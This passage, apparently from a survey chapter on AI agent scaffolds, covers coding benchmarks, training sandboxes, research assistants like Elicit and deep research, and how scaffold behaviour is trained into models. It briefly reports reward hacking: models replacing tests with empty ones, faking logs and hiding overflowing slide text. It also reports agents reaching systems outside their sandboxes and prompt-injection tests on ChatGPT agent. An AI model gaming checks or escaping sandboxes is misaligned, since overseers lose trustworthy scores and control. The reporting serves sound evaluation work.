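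The answers had also leaked into training data. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, each reproduced details of problem reports or fixes from memory. Because flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, small improvements were by then hard to interpret. These problems affect SWE-agent's comparison of interfaces less than its absolute scores, because both interfaces used the same model on the same tasks.

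A project may also reject a fix that passes the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches written by models. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected many patches that had passed.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces the problem to where the tasks come from. Programmers wrote the reports and tests for one another, often after long discussions, and a test written to check one change may reject a different solution that works just as well. Like the shell, this material was made for people, and evaluators couldn't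 use it unchanged to test agents.

### Sandboxes as training grounds

Developers also use sandboxes to train models through reinforcement learning. Training on a maths problem requires only a question and a way to check the answer, but each attempt at a coding task needs a computer with files, installed programs and tests. The test results provide the score, whereas a person using Code Interpreter would judge the answer themselves. Lambert describes these environments as the bottleneck in training agents.

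One project he discusses, TMax, generated about 14,600 such environments, with tasks ranging from a single command to workflows of 30 to 60 steps. Training one model with 9 billion parameters took two to three days, and the sandboxes alone cost about $3,150. Kimi K3's developers created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training. Some contained imitations of Gmail, Slack and Notion, so that the model could practise office work without sending real messages. A sandbox could spend up to 98% of its existence waiting for the model's next output. The developers therefore built machines whose state they could save in 133 milliseconds, which made pausing them practical.

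Practicing in a sandbox also lets an agent use WebGPT's best-of-64 sampling for actions, because it can make 64 attempts, each in its own copy of a simulated airline, without charging a real customer.

Training can also teach models to cheat, because it rewards whatever earns a high score. In some attempts during TMax's training, the model replaced the test files with ones that did nothing, or faked a program by printing made-up logs. GLM-5's developers trained it to make presentation slides, and it learned to hide text that ran off the page so that the slide measured the right size. They fixed this by changing the software that displayed the slides.

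### What isolation has to guarantee

The two uses of a sandbox make different demands:

| | One person's spreadsheet | Thousands of unattended training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Other users must not be able to read the file | One attempt must not affect the files or score of another |
| Starting point | Earlier results should remain available during the conversation | Each attempt at a task should start from the same state |
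| Internet | The developer can block it, at some cost in usefulness | Tasks may need outside services, but the agent must not find the answers there |
| Checking | The user looks at the result | The agent must not be able to change or bypass the tests |

Isolation during training therefore has to prevent cheating as well as protect the computer. A repository's history may include the fix the model is supposed to write. When training Nemotron, NVIDIA's developers deleted the later history from each sandbox and blocked access to GitHub, where the agent could have looked up the fix. Kimi K3's developers used both tests the model could see and hidden ones, and added a detector for attempts to exploit the kernel, the core of the operating system.

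Scale makes rare failures matter too. If one sandbox in a million had an exploitable gap, someone analyzing a spreadsheet would almost certainly never encounter it, but about 51 of Kimi K3's 51 million sandboxes would have one. If an attempt that exploited a gap scored well, training would make the model more likely to repeat it. No one can read the logs of 51 million sandboxes, so developers depend on software to detect such exploits.

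In 2024, Wang and colleagues warned that, in the worst case, an agent with free use of code might break out of its sandbox and carry out a cyber-attack, a scenario they compared to science-fiction films. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. Lambert lists one such case among his examples of models gaming their scores.

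## Research loops: from cited answers to long investigations

A research assistant handles questions that can't be answered from a single page, such as whether iron supplements would help a particular person. It searches several times, reads what it finds and writes a report with sources. Early products followed steps that engineers had written in advance. OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, uses a model that chooses its own steps. Five months later, OpenAI combined it with Operator, so one system could research a trip and book it.

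### The steps of an investigation

*The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, the research organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit, sets out the iron question as a procedure. The researcher first clarifies what kind of iron is meant and for what benefit. They then search for papers and check whether each one studied similar people, whether it is a randomised controlled trial (which assigns participants to treatments by chance) or an analysis of several such trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough. The researcher discards any study that fails a check and summarises the rest. If none pass, the last step is to "relax my question and go back" to the search.

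Most research assistants run some version of this loop:

```
questions = split(request)
notes = []
while questions and budget_left():
    pages = search(questions)
    notes = notes + read(pages, questions)
    questions = find_gaps(request, notes)
return write_report(request, notes)
```

Suppose a runner who is often tired asks a research system about iron. The first search finds only trials of people with anaemia, which she doesn't have, so the system searches for trials in people with low iron stores and normal blood counts. It finds two, but neither mentions side effects, so it runs a third search for those before writing the report.

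Basic RAG has no equivalent of `find_gaps`. This step is difficult because the model has to detect that something is missing from pages that all look relevant. If it misses the anaemia problem, the report will be well sourced, but its evidence will be about people unlike the runner.

### Elicit's inspectable steps

Ought built Elicit through task decomposition, dividing a task into steps small enough for a model to do and a person to check. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) describes how Elicit's developers improved those steps. They ran the system on papers for which they knew the right answers, found the step that had failed, and rewrote it or split it further. To help with this, they built ICE, a program that displays the input and output of every model call in a run.

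One task was to find out whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. In Elicit's existing method, a small model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and a language model answered from the top one. This method gave the right yes-or-no answer for 71% of 48 trials and described the placebo correctly for 25% of 20 trials. All 14 wrong yes-or-no answers were about trials that did use a placebo, and each time the ranking step had missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly.

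The developers therefore had the model check every paragraph for evidence of a placebo and combined the answers. They also had it list the trial's groups and look for a placebo group among them. To describe the placebo, the model read several of the best paragraphs together. Accuracy rose to 98% on the yes-or-no question and 65% on the description.

The record of each run showed that almost all of the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from the paragraph checks rather than the list of groups. The developers also tried a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", which scored 94% on that question but described only 10% of the placebos correctly. The elaborate method therefore had little advantage on the yes-or-no question.

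Adding a step could also make results worse. In a second task, the model had to report how many participants had kept to their treatment. Better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but adding a step to remove unnecessary paragraphs lowered it to 54%. The developers could not get this step to discard irrelevant text without also losing text needed for the answer.

This method makes errors easy to locate, but someone has to look for them separately for each task. Reppert and colleagues expected models trained on final results to eventually outperform systems built this way, unless the tools for building such systems improved.

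### Pipelines for searching the web

Perplexity, an AI search company, used web searches to answer questions in a fixed series of steps. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as a pipeline that expands the user's query, retrieves information and generates an answer. A later version called Pro Search also splits up questions that need several searches. LangChain's customer story *An AI answer engine that lets you handle complex query searches* gives the example of asking where LangChain's founders studied.

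Google released its first Deep Research product in December 2024. Sang and colleagues credit it with moving AI search from a single round to repeated rounds, although early versions still relied on an engineered pipeline to manage the searches and the final report.

Sang and colleagues consider pipelines well suited to commercial products because engineers can inspect or replace any stage. But they say pipelines require a lot of manual design, are sensitive to prompt wording, and are less reliable on complex questions.

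### A model that directs the research

Josh Tobin, a leader of OpenAI's deep research, had built agents as pipelines at a startup. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, he describes drawing a graph of operations in which people fixed the overall order and a language model made some of the decisions. His team could build prototypes quickly this way, but they soon failed in real use because the team could not anticipate every situation. The models also made poor decisions within the graph because nobody had trained them for those decisions.

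For deep research, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train a version of its o3 model on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. The model decides what to search for, when to analyse data in Python and when to abandon an approach. A run typically takes 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025).

On GAIA, a set of real-world questions that require browsing and other tools, deep research scored 67.4%, compared with 63.6% for the best earlier system. It scored 74.3% on the easiest of the three levels and 47.6% on the hardest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. Deep research used a browser and Python in that test, so the difference reflects its tools as well as its training.

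The case for letting the model direct the process rests largely on the developers' experience, because OpenAI's announcement does not compare deep research with a pipeline built around the same model. The developers didn't recommend this approach for everything. Isa Fulford, who led the product with Tobin, said a fixed workflow makes sense when the work is predictable. Tobin advised putting firm rules in ordinary code, for example to keep a model away from a database it must not touch.

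### Why long pipelines fail

If a pipeline never repairs an error and needs every step to succeed, its chance of success falls with each step, as with the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ:

```
0.95^5  = 0.77
0.95^20 = 0.36
0.95^50 = 0.08
```

A pipeline with 95% reliable steps is therefore usable for a five-step question and close to useless for a fifty-step investigation.

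Checking changes this calculation. Suppose the system checks each step, notices a share d of the errors, and repeats a failed step once. The step now ends correctly if the first attempt works, or if it fails, the check catches the error and the second attempt works:

```
p_checked = p + (1 - p) × d × p
```

| Share of errors noticed | Success of each step | Success of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
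| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.8% | 95% |

Even a check that misses half of the errors raises the success rate from 36% to 59%.

Some errors become visible only later. The system might confuse two drugs with similar names at step 3 and notice only at step 15, when the doses don't match. Repeating step 15 won't fix the error, so the system has to return to step 3 and discard everything that depended on it. The later it finds the error, the more work it loses. Suppose each step independently has a 95% chance of being right. If a perfect check runs after every fifth step, and the system can redo each block of five once, a 20-step run succeeds 81% of the time. With a single check at the end and one chance to redo the whole run, it succeeds 59% of the time.

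Engineers can write checks and retries into a pipeline too, but they have to predict what will go wrong. If each step can end in three ways that need different responses, five steps allow 3⁵, or 243, paths. A model that chooses the next step can respond to a problem nobody predicted, if it notices it. Models often miss problems, as the unchecked work in OSWorld 2.0 showed.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first. But a model that repeats a bad search in slightly different words may get many of the same results, as Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent did.

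However, research often doesn't need every step to succeed, because several sources may contain the same fact. If four paragraphs of a paper mention a placebo and a model recognises each mention 70% of the time, it will miss all four only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). This redundancy probably explains much of Elicit's improvement on the yes-or-no question, since the old method depended on one paragraph and the new one checked them all.

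Repeating a whole investigation can help in the same way. When OpenAI ran deep research 64 times on each GAIA question and took the consensus answer, the score on the hardest level rose from 47.6% to 58.0%. OpenAI also reports that deep research did better on expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. Extra calls let the model read more sources as well as backtrack, so this result can't show how much of the gain came from backtracking.

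### ChatGPT agent: research and action on one computer

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combines deep research's ability to investigate and write reports, Operator's visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside data such as Google Drive. OpenAI had called both earlier products agents, but deep research worked much like an assistant because it produced a report for a person to read and act on.

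The two products had complementary weaknesses. Operator was poor at reading long articles, and deep research could not click through a site's filters or reach pages behind a login. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Casey Chu of the Operator team recalls that a colleague analysed users' requests to Operator and found that many were research tasks or combined research with taking action, such as "Research this trip for me, then book it."

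ChatGPT agent runs its tools on one virtual computer, so a file that one tool saves is available to the others. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the model opening a page in its text or visual browser, downloading a file, editing it with a terminal command and viewing the result in the visual browser. If the tools were separate products, the user would have to move the file between them, or the model would have to copy its contents through the context window, where a large table might not fit.

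The model can also choose the more efficient tool for each part of a job. Edward Sun, another member of the team, gives the example of finding and booking a restaurant. The model can read reviews in the text browser, which is fast, and switch to the visual browser to look at photos of the food and check for available tables. According to Chu, the model learned during training when to use each tool, without instructions from the team.

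Sun also says that the team saw "lots of positive transfers" between research, computer use and making slides, which made a single agent more sensible than several specialised ones. By this account, a skill trained for one product helped with another, though the team gave no figures. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%, 17.4 points more than deep research. The new system had both a different model and more tools, so the gain can't be credited to the merger alone.

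The merged system scored lower than o3 with browsing on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, answering 91.4% correctly compared with 95.4%. OpenAI found cases where ChatGPT agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the expected answers, but did not report how many. OpenAI also kept the original deep research as a separate option because it gives longer, more detailed answers by default.

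Combining research with action created new risks. Fulford points out that deep research could only read, whereas an agent asked to buy something might order a hundred versions to make sure the user is satisfied. As with Operator, OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before certain actions. In OpenAI's tests, the model did so for 91.0% of the actions that required it and for every financial transaction. OpenAI considers the 91.0% figure an underestimate because of problems with the test.

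The merger also gave one system access to private files and untrusted web pages, along with a way to send information out. OpenAI tested whether prompt injection could make the model fetch private data and leak it through the visual browser. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. These tests covered the model alone, without OpenAI's monitors and filters. At launch, OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and restricted the terminal's internet access to downloading images and certain datasets.

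The amount of supervision varies within a single task. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry places the product at levels 2 to 4 (collaborator, consultant and approver) on the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues. A user can take over the browser, but the agent sometimes continues if she doesn't answer a question.

### Accuracy and source use in 2026

When OpenAI launched deep research, it warned that the model sometimes invented facts, could fail to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often conveyed its uncertainty badly. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict its searches to sites they trust and connect it to other data through MCP. This helps people who already know which sources are good, but they must do part of the judging themselves.

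Elicit has published the most detailed 2026 figures on individual research steps. In May, it reported results across 994 of Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence: 95% for search recall (the share of relevant studies that the search found), 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full papers and 96% for extracting data.

These stages run in sequence, so their errors add up. If the screening figures also measure how many relevant studies the system kept, and errors at each stage are independent, about 91% of relevant studies would reach extraction (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99). The system would find, keep and correctly extract about 88%. In a review that should include 20 studies, it would lose or misread two or three on average. These errors may not matter if the remaining studies agree, but a lost study could be the only large trial.

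In July, Elicit reported that its paper search retrieved more of the papers that biomedical experts rely on than five other search systems did. In August, it published results from BioDecisionBench, a benchmark it built to measure how many of the important considerations a system raises when advising on drug development. Elicit reported 76.7% for its Research Agent and 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. The difference could come from the scaffold, the underlying model or access to specialised databases, and raising more considerations doesn't guarantee a better decision.

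Elicit ran all of these tests on its own product and also designed BioDecisionBench. The Cochrane figures are the most informative because they cover many reviews by outside experts and show where a system loses evidence. They are less useful for judging performance on open-ended questions, which have no expert review to compare against.

### Reports that nobody reads in full

Elicit has moved somewhat closer to OpenAI's approach. Elicit (2025) introduced an agent that asks clarifying questions, turns the user's request into a "systematic program" and runs it. Ought's developers had written such steps by hand, but the system now generates them for each request. The August 2026 version adds checks on the reasoning process to the scaffold.

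In July 2026, Elicit also announced that other companies' software, including agents, could call its older steps for search, screening, extraction and reporting as tools. Ought had kept these steps small so that people could inspect them. Elicit argued that developers could combine the steps in different ways without losing rigour because it had tested each one separately. Claude Code, for example, can request searches and whole systematic reviews through Elicit's MCP server.

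General assistants can combine research tools in the same way. In *What If Claude or ChatGPT Could Search Academic Databases For You*, university librarian Tay (2026) describes asking Claude to find recent papers through one academic search service, take the top three, and use another service to count how many later studies cite each one supportively or critically. He would see the final comparison without needing to look at the search results or the citing studies himself.

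Other uses involve far more text. Elicit introduced its API with the example of a user who has 30 compounds to check and can run a report on each one in a loop instead of requesting them by hand. Users can also schedule the agent to look for new evidence every week or to keep a survey of competing products up to date. We can't tell from these examples how many reports go unread, but someone who wants 30 compounds checked may well read a summary table and open only a few reports.

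If each report has a 95% chance of reaching the right conclusion, and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is only 21%. On average, one or two will be wrong. Even if every report cites its sources carefully, the citations only help if someone opens a report that is wrong. If a script keeps only the compounds that the reports describe as safe, one mistaken report can eliminate a promising drug, and no one will have a reason to read that report.

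## How scaffolds were trained into models

In 2022, a developer who wanted a model to search, read the results and search again had to write that sequence into a prompt or a program. OpenAI trained its deep research model on browsing tasks, so it can work this way without a fixed sequence. Behaviour is model-native when training has put it into the model's weights, so that the scaffold no longer has to prescribe it. Planning and the choice of tools have largely become model-native since 2024, but scaffolds still affect performance. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% on a benchmark with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

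### Two definitions

Sang and colleagues express the difference in two formulas:

```
pipeline:       a = f_pipeline(π_θ)
model-native:   π_agent ≡ π_θ
```

Here, π stands for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation, and θ stands for the model's weights, so π_θ is the model's own policy. In the first formula, the model's output passes through f_pipeline before it becomes the agent's action, a. f_pipeline is the layer people have built around the model to constrain it, which can be a program or a prompt. In the second formula, the agent's policy is identical to the model's, so the model's output directly determines the action.

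For example, a pipeline for finding flights might always search three nearby airports, then have the model rank the results and write a summary. If a strike has grounded all flights, the model can't check train times, because the pipeline has no step for that. A model-native agent with the same tools and a train search could switch to trains as soon as it read about the strike.

No working agent fits the second formula exactly, because software still runs the tools and usually limits the number of steps. Nearly every agent also gets some written instructions, which count as part of a pipeline under the first definition. The formulas are therefore more useful for describing one behaviour at a time than a whole agent. For example, an agent may decide when to search but still depend on a program to stop it before a purchase.

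Sang and colleagues also explain why prompts alone are fragile. A model given worked examples of step-by-step reasoning tends to continue the pattern, but it may lose the pattern when a question differs from the examples. This is because ordinary text contains many questions and answers but few complete records of how someone got from one to the other, so the model has had little training on the steps. To make the behaviour more reliable, developers have to change the weights, either by having the model imitate successful runs or by rewarding it for results.

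### Imitating successful transcripts

Suppose a scaffold instructs a capable model to write a plan before it edits any code. A developer runs this system on thousands of tasks, discards the failures and keeps a transcript of each success. A second model, often a smaller one, then trains on the transcripts. At each step it receives the context as it stood at that moment, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make the recorded output more likely. In symbols, it reduces this loss:

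```
L = - Σ m(t) × log p(t)
```

Here p(t) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded token at position t. The mask m(t) is 1 if the first model wrote that token and 0 if it came from the user or a tool. With the mask, the second model learns to request a file but not to recite its contents.

If the planning instruction stays in the transcripts, the second model trained on them learns to plan well when a scaffold includes that instruction. If the developer deletes the instruction before training, the model learns to plan without it. OpenAI, for function calling, and Meta, for Toolformer, also trained models on examples of tool use.

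A model trained this way can learn only what the transcripts contain. Sang and colleagues note that it would be extremely expensive to have people write out every step of a task such as a research report, and that machine-made transcripts are limited by the ability of the model that produces them. Keeping only successful transcripts doesn't remove bad habits. If a model opened ten irrelevant files before it found the fault, a model trained on that transcript learns to open irrelevant files too.

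### Rewarding results

Reinforcement learning can train a model without demonstrations of the steps. One common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced to train a mathematics model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version for answers graded only as right or wrong.

Suppose the question is where the architect of a certain bridge studied, and the model attempts it four times:

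| Attempt | What the model did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the architect's name, then for their education | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Answered from memory | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Searched once with the whole question, then guessed | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Read a page about the bridge, then one about the architect | 1 | +1 |

The advantage measures how much better an attempt did than the others in its group:

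```
advantage = (score - mean) / standard deviation
```

The mean score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Some software computes the standard deviation slightly differently, which would give advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among those that affect the method's behaviour.

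The algorithm then makes the model's words more likely in attempts 1 and 4 and less likely in attempts 2 and 3. It limits how far each batch of attempts can move the model. With a limit of 20%, if the model gave the first token of its first search a probability of 0.30, a rise to 0.36 would count in full and any further rise would add nothing. An additional penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

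The model became more likely to search twice because the attempts that did so were right, even though nobody had told it that the question needed two searches. However, every word in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, including the words of any pointless search. Pointless searches should also turn up in failed attempts, where training discourages them, so the two effects should partly cancel out over many questions.

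If all four attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, which is one reason developers often begin with imitation. If one attempt in four succeeds, the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, larger than in the evenly split group. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes this effect as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

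### Learning when to search

Models were first prompted to search and later trained to do it. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) traces this change from systems such as ReAct, which prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and searching, to Toolformer, which trained a model on examples, and then to models rewarded for correct final answers.

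*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models in this last way. The prompt told the model to reason whenever it received new information and allowed it to search any number of times, but gave no advice on which questions needed a search or how to word a query. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the expected one and 0 if it didn't, with no separate reward for searching.

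Ordinary code handled the other steps. When the model finished writing a query, the code fetched three passages from a copy of Wikipedia and added them to the context. If the model wrote neither a query nor an answer, the code inserted a line telling it to rethink. The code also stopped the run after a set number of actions.

The researchers trained models on two sets of questions and tested them on those and five others. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters.

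| Method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| No search, no extra training | 18.1% |
| Prompted to alternate reasoning and search (IRCoT) | 23.9% |
| One search before answering (RAG) | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (Search-R1) | 43.1% |

Before training, the model did worse with repeated searches than with a single one. Another prompted system, Search-o1, scored only 20.6%. The scaffold let the model search again, but the model apparently did this badly. After training, repeated search became the best method on all seven sets.

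Some of this improvement has little to do with search. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 9.5 points even without a search engine, perhaps partly because the model learned to answer in the short form that exact-match scoring requires. The RAG model had no such training. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained the same way but with one fixed search, which would have been a fairer test of letting the model decide when to search.

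The model trained with Search-R1 searched more as training went on, whereas the prompted agent that Ferrazzi and colleagues tested rarely searched twice. Search-R1's reward did not penalize searches, so training did little to make the model stop early. A developer whose users are waiting for an answer might subtract a small amount from the reward each time the model searches.

Jin and colleagues also had to exclude the retrieved passages from training, with the same kind of mask as in imitation. Without the mask, the score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. Their best result came from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO, which uses the group's average instead, learned faster, but its rewards collapsed in long training runs, and the same model scored 35.0% with it. With a version of the model already trained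 to follow instructions, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO, at 39.6% to 38.5%. *ReSearch* (2025) describes another system that used GRPO to learn to search without any example reasoning steps.

### What coding models learn from a scaffold

A model trained to imitate a scaffold's transcripts may learn the scaffold's peculiarities as well as good work. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested this with coding models. Most open datasets of coding transcripts come from a single scaffold, OpenHands. The paper compared models trained on such data with their base models, in OpenHands and three other scaffolds. The figures are percentages of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

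| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it in OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it in OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Both trained models did best in OpenHands. SWE-Lego did very badly in OpenCode, which could not read the format of its tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise these losses, but the table also shows that much of the training carried over, since both trained models beat their base models in every scaffold apart from that format failure.

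Mixing scaffolds in the training data did not fully stop performance from depending on the scaffold. Another model, Nex-N1, was trained on transcripts in several formats, but it scored 50.8% in Claude Code, about the same in OpenHands, and only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that planning caused much of the difference between scaffolds. They distinguished explicit planning, in which the model writes a plan before acting, from implicit planning, which covers behavior such as how long the model explores before editing and what it does after a failure. Claude Code has a separate planning stage, while mini-SWE-agent has none.

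To test this, they needed to run other companies' models inside Claude Code, which normally uses Anthropic's. Their software, DCAS, intercepts the messages between a scaffold and its model and translates them for a different model. It didn't work with every scaffold; Codex stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges.

The researchers first gave one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, plans from different sources. It solved 42.8% of tasks with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Plans from Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, helped slightly less. The researchers attribute the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans entirely to their quality. But the planning model could spend up to 500 turns exploring the project first, so it may have already done part of the repair by identifying the fault.

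For the main experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues had the model GLM-4.7 write a plan inside Claude Code and then carry it out. They kept 576 successful runs. They trained one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on only the planning turns and another on the complete runs, then tested each copy with and without a request to write a plan.

| Training | No plan requested | Model writes a plan first |
|---|---|---|
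| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning turns only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

Training on planning turns alone raised the score by 11 points, or 55 tasks, when the model wasn't asked for a plan. Those transcripts contained no code changes, so the model can't have learned how to write a repair from them.

The 576 planning phases supplied 14,162 training examples, or about 25 turns each. A plan takes only one or a few turns to write, so most of the others were presumably steps such as searching the project and opening files. The model could therefore learn how to investigate a fault with Claude Code's tools, which would help whether or not it wrote a plan afterwards. A model trained on a scaffold's output learns from the whole sequence of work, and the step a stage is named after may be a small part of it.

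This experiment can't establish that planning turns in particular caused the 11-point gain. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from seeing any successful work in the same setting, and they didn't train a model on execution turns alone. If such a model had improved just as much, practice in Claude Code generally would explain the gain.

The model trained on complete runs also gained 3 points from writing a plan first, while the one trained only on planning gained nothing. A model may have to see plans carried out before it can use its own. But the 3-point gain represents 15 tasks, so another run might give a somewhat different result.

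The researchers then tested the model trained on complete runs in scaffolds it had not seen during this training. When neither model wrote a plan, it beat the untrained model by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. When both wrote plans, the differences were 7.6, 5.2 and 2.0. Thangarajah and colleagues report larger gains of 7.0 points for mini-SWE-agent and 3.4 for OpenCode, but these compare a trained model that plans with an untrained one that doesn't. They conclude that the model learned a transferable skill and did not just memorise one scaffold. The figures support a weaker version of this claim, since the gain was considerably smaller outside Claude Code and the 1.6 points in OpenCode amount to only eight tasks.

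### Which tools a model can replace

A model that can absorb a scaffold's habits may also be able to absorb some of its tools. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a model that answers questions about images. The model began with tools for reading text, extracting data from charts and locating objects.

The model first learned to use the tools by imitation. During reinforcement learning, the software gave it the tools' results less and less often, and stopped entirely after 500 of the 600 rounds. Whenever the software withheld a result, the model had to write a prediction of the tool's output. The reward included a bonus for matching the real output, which the software computed but did not show to the model.

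Without any tools, the finished model averaged 74.3 on the researchers' tests, compared with 70.8 for a model that had ordinary reinforcement learning and never used tools during that stage. Working without tools was also 3.6 times as fast as calling them.

Cui and colleagues found a clear limit to what the model could absorb. Image models often receive a reduced version of a picture, in which small print may be illegible, though a tool that works on the original can still read it. The researchers measured what share of the questions that a tool could help answer the model had learned to answer without one, through earlier practice with tools. With ordinary training in tool use, this share peaked at about 19% when the evidence survived the reduction. When it didn't, the share stayed at about 2%, no more than noise. Using larger images removed most of the difference.

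Training can replace a tool that works something out from material the model already has, but not one that supplies missing information. For example, a model could learn to divide 400 by 1,400 without a calculator, but training can't give it tomorrow's fares from Boston to Lisbon.

A model that has absorbed a tool is also less accurate than the tool itself. The model's imitations of tool output scored 0.783 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That may be good enough for a general question about a chart, but an agent about to pay an invoice should still run the tool that reads the amount.

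### The same model with two scaffolds

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark provides a recent test of whether better models make scaffolds unnecessary. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved all six levels after OpenAI changed two settings in the software around it. One setting retained the model's reasoning from earlier requests, and the other turned on compaction, which shortens a long conversation as Codex does.

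ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Scaffold | What it carries from one request to the next | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's reasoning state, with long conversations compacted | 99.9% | $19,000 |

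Both tests used the same weights, so the 37-point difference came from the software. With the Standard scaffold, a model that works out what a switch does but leaves it out of its notes may have to discover it again. This probably also explains the Standard scaffold's higher cost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast on the games both versions solved.

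TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at a reasoning effort of "none", 34 points more than with the Standard scaffold at maximum effort. Because there was so little reasoning to retain, much of the benefit may have come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

The model made a large difference too. With the Standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, crediting the model with an improvement that came partly from the scaffold.

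Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, claims an even larger effect. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands scaffold and 30.16% without it. The claim concerns the company's own product and needs independent confirmation.

These results are evidence against the view that scaffolds are only temporary, but they concern a particular kind of scaffold. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter preserves and shortens the record of the model's earlier work, whereas early scaffolds told the model how to plan or which move to try. A future model might close some of the gap by learning to take better notes, but it would still need somewhere to keep them.

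### What stays outside the model

Sang and colleagues describe a similar change in what scaffolds do. At first the software compensates for a weakness in the model, and once training has fixed that weakness, the software supports the model instead. When models could not reliably plan a series of tool calls, developers wrote workflows that did it for them. Later models learned to choose the calls themselves, and developers turned to standard connections such as MCP.

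The division now looks roughly like this:

| Function | What training can put into the weights | What software still does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | When to search and what to ask | Runs the query and returns the pages |
| Planning | How to divide a task and when to change course | Limits the steps, time and money |
| Tool use | Which tool to call and with what arguments | Runs the tool and returns the result |
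| Memory | What to record and when to look it up | Stores the record between calls |
| Permission | When to ask the user | Blocks the action until the user agrees |

Execution has to stay outside, since even a perfectly trained travel agent needs the airline's system to issue a ticket.

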